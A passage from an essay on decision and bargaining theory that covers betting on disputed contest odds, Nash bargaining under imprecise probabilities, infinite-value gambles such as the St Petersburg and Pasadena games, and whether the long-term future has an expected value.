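Factions that disagree about who would win a contest can't bet on its result without holding it, so they need to bet on something else they can observe. Suppose they disagree about whether A's new defence system works. A thinks there is an 80% chance that it does, and B thinks the chance is 20%. Both think that A would win the contest five times in six if the system works and one time in six if it doesn't, so each expects to win 70% of the time. If they test the system and give all 100 units to A if it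 works and to B if it fails, each expects 80 units. Such bets make the lottery point of (70, 70) feasible, and the Nash solution from that point is (80, 80).

However, the side that loses the test would still have a one-in-six chance of winning the contest. If nobody can enforce the bet, the loser will fight rather than accept less than 16.7 units. The winner can then get at most 83.3 units from the bet, so each side expects 0.8 × 83.3 + 0.2 × 16.7 = 70, the same as from fighting. Critch and Russell accept that their result helps only if the parties will uphold the contract after the bets are settled. They also assume that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees.

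The gains also exist only in the parties' own estimates. Someone who thought both test results were equally likely would expect 50 units for each faction, the same as from an even split. Someone who thought red and green were equally likely would expect the bet to be worth 15 each to Alice and Bob, less than the 20 each would get from splitting the cake. Efficiency doesn't determine whether it is good to satisfy both parties' beliefs when at least one of them must be badly wrong.

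### Odds of a contest that never happens

Even if the parties agree on a number, it is hard to say what would make it correct. Tomasik asks why two evenly matched bull seals fight over a harem of 100 cows when each could take 50. He guesses that animals may find it harder to estimate the odds than to fight, or that their estimates would drift away from the truth without fights to correct them. The estimates of factions that always settle could drift in the same way, since each settlement prevents a conflict that could have tested the odds.

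Forecasters could supply the odds, but a contest for the long-term future has few precedents, so a good record of predicting elections or ordinary wars may not be a reason to trust their forecasts here.

A model of conflict can replace judgment with measurements, but the answer depends on its assumptions. Tomasik suggests that each side's chance might be roughly proportional to its resources. Economists often use a more general formula, in which A's chance is

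aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ),

where a and b are the two sides' strengths and r measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. If A is half as strong as B, its chance is 33% when r is 1, 20% when r is 2 and 11% when r is 3. The factions could agree completely about how strong they are and still disagree about whether A should get a third of the future or a ninth. Gan had to choose a similar number in his model of racing AI labs.

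Suppose the evidence only shows that A's chance is somewhere between 10% and 30%. What the parties do with this range depends on their attitude to it:

| How each faction uses the range | A's minimum | B's minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst for itself | 10 | 70 | 20 units to bargain over |
| Uses the midpoint | 20 | 80 | Only 20/80 |
| Assumes the best for itself | 30 | 90 | No deal |

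Cautious factions behave as if the contest would destroy 20 units, so the plain Nash solution gives each of them half of those units on top of what it counts on getting from the contest, and the division is 20/80. With two factions that have linear values, this method always gives the midpoint of the range. If they knew nothing about the odds, each would count on zero and they would split the resource equally.

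With three factions, a faction whose own odds are clear can gain from uncertainty about the others' odds. Suppose everyone agrees that A has a 20% chance, B has between 20% and 40%, and C has the rest, between 40% and 60%. If all three are cautious, their minimums are 20, 20 and 40 units. The plain Nash solution divides the remaining 20 units equally, so A gets 26.7 although nobody thinks it has more than a 20% chance. The weighted solution would avoid this only if the factions could agree on a single set of weights, which they did not have to begin with.

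The factions could agree on a proxy for the odds instead, such as each side's share of the world's wealth or the result of a war game. A proxy gives a definite number that each side can check. But a side that knows the proxy in advance will spend resources improving its score, and the score may have little to do with who would win.

This problem doesn't arise for moral theories, because the probabilities are a person's own credences. She may be unsure whether her credence in a theory is 10% or 30%, but she isn't trying to predict the outcome of a contest.

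### Favourites that have no average value

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt exclude most of the remaining problems by assuming that each theory ranks options by expected utility and that the utilities of the available options form a bounded, convex set.

| Problem | Assumption that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Better and better options without limit | Bounded utilities |
| An option with infinite expected value | Bounded utilities |
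| An option with no expected value | Expected utility |
| A theory that judges gambles by their worst result | Expected utility |
| A theory with circular preferences | Expected utility |
| Options that approach a maximum but never reach it | None |

A party can lack a favourite option even if its utilities are bounded. Suppose option n is worth 1 − 1/n to party 1, for every positive whole number n, and worth 0 to party 2 if n is odd and 0.9 if n is even. Party 1 always prefers a later option, so it has no favourite, and party 2's utility keeps alternating between 0 and 0.9 as n grows. Party 1 could accept any option worth within 0.001 of 1, but these include both odd and even options, so party 2's utility would depend on which one party 1 picked. This problem doesn't arise when people choose from a finite list.

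In the St Petersburg gamble, a person wins 2ⁿ units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ, for every positive whole number n. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If this gamble is a party's favourite option, the expected value of its fallback is infinite whether the party has a 50% or a 0.01% chance of winning the draw.

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes measuring such gambles with the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite numbers of different sizes. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number called ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. A 20% chance of the gamble is then worth 0.2ω, so the probabilities matter again. But any compromise with a finite value is worth infinitely less, so the party would refuse it and insist on its 20% chance of the gamble.

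Infinite losses have the opposite effect. In an earlier example, someone had 99% credence in theory X and 1% in theory Y, and Y's favourite option was worth −10,000 on X. The weighted Nash solution still gave X's favourite an 89% chance. If Y's favourite were worth −100,000 or less on X, X's representative would want so much to avoid the draw that the weighted solution would be the compromise for certain, although it was worth 10 points less on X than X's favourite. Using hyperreal numbers doesn't change this, because an infinitely bad option makes X's fallback infinitely bad even at a credence of 1%, and a loss of 10 points is then negligible.

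The Pasadena game, which two philosophers introduced in 2004, has no expected value. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, she wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The outcomes therefore contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. In that order, the sum approaches 0.69. Adding two gains for every loss makes it approach 1.04 instead. Other orders can give any total, and the game has no correct order.

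Any lottery that includes the game has the same problem. If one party's favourite option has this kind of value for a second party, the expected value of the second party's fallback is undefined, however unlikely the first party is to win. The philosopher Mark Colyvan argued that the question of whether to play the game is badly posed. The game's inventors reject this in *Perplexing expectations* (2006).

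The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed valuing the game by its weak expectation, the number that the average result will probably be close to after many plays. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander 2011) uses a modified version of the game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor guide to the value of playing once. This objection would also apply to a lottery over the long-term future, because the factions could hold it only once.

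Ord's method also has trouble with sums that keep swinging between gains and losses. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either infinitely positive or infinitely negative, depending on an arbitrary choice in how mathematicians construct the hyperreal numbers, so Ord treats its sign as indeterminate. But adding 7 to one term raises the sum by 7 whatever the choice. A party could therefore know that an agreement is 7 points better than the lottery without knowing what either is worth.

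### Whether the future has an expected value

Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the actual long-term future, like these games, plausibly has no expected value if its value is the sum of the value in everyone's lives. Suppose life spreads to many places so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. If each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out, life could last enormously long, and the lives in it could be good or bad on average. Very large totals, both positive and negative, would then be unlikely, but not unlikely enough for the expected value to exist.

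Wilkinson claims only that this model deserves more than zero probability, not that it is correct. As with the Pasadena game, any chance that it is correct makes the whole expected value undefined. Under expected value theory, someone who cares about the sum of all future value then couldn't even say that two breakfast cereals were equally good choices. Adopting a stronger theory could avoid this problem. Wilkinson argues that several existing proposals fail in realistic cases, and describes one that may succeed.

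This is a problem for the factions for which the lottery gives the simplest answer. A faction that wants as many happy lives as possible, with no limit and no aversion to risk, has linear values, but it may not be able to calculate its expected utility from winning. The 20/80 division can still be justified if the faction compares its options separately for each possible value K of using all the resources. For any given K, a guaranteed 20% of the resources is worth 0.2K, and so is a 20% chance of all of them. The faction could therefore treat the two as equally good even if K has no expected value. This method gives no answer if an agreement changes how likely each K is, as an agreement to reduce the risk of extinction would.

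A simpler solution is to assume that utility is bounded. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) explains that utility must be bounded in the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives a person's probabilities and utilities from her choices. Savage assumed that she can rank every possible act, including ones that attach ever larger prizes to ever less likely events. A bound on utility gives every such act an expected value. Ord objects that this is a drastic way to fix a technical problem, because it changes how people should rank ordinary finite options.

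How much a bound on utility changes the division depends on how high the bound is. Suppose a share s of the resources has utility s/(s + k), which has a limit of 1. If k is 10, the limit is 11 times the utility of having everything. Faction A, with a 20% chance of winning, would then accept 18.5% of the resources in place of the lottery, and the faction with an 80% chance would accept 78.4%, so proportional shares are still almost exactly right. If k is 0.1, the limit is only 1.1 times the utility of having everything. The factions would accept 2.2% and 26.7%, so A's share could be anything from 2% to 73%. A high bound therefore gives the lottery a definite value without changing the division much, but a faction needs a reason to choose it besides the convenient result.

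Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a third response, which is to give zero credence to sufficiently outlandish possibilities. That may be reasonable for the Pasadena game, but it is harder to defend for Wilkinson's model, because it requires certainty that life won't spread and survive in the way he describes.

### Theories that reject expected utility

Some moral theories don't rank gambles by expected utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would like to cover people who believe such theories, but don't know how to adapt bargaining theory to them. They point out that maximizing expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

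A theory with circular preferences may have no best option for its representative to carry out after winning the draw. If it ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a, she could pick one of the three at random, but the theory would rank another option above whichever she picked. Lloyd's Position Maximin can choose between deals without expected values, but the representative still has to know which deals are better than the lottery.

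A theory that judges every gamble by its worst possible result gives the lottery a definite value, but that value doesn't depend on the credences. Suppose Abdullah's two theories both worked this way. The draw leads to either leaflets or cash, so its worst result is 10 on the all-species theory and 0 on the humans-only theory. The fallback is then (10, 0), the same as the anti-utopia point on the Pareto frontier, whether his credences are 50/50 or 99/1.
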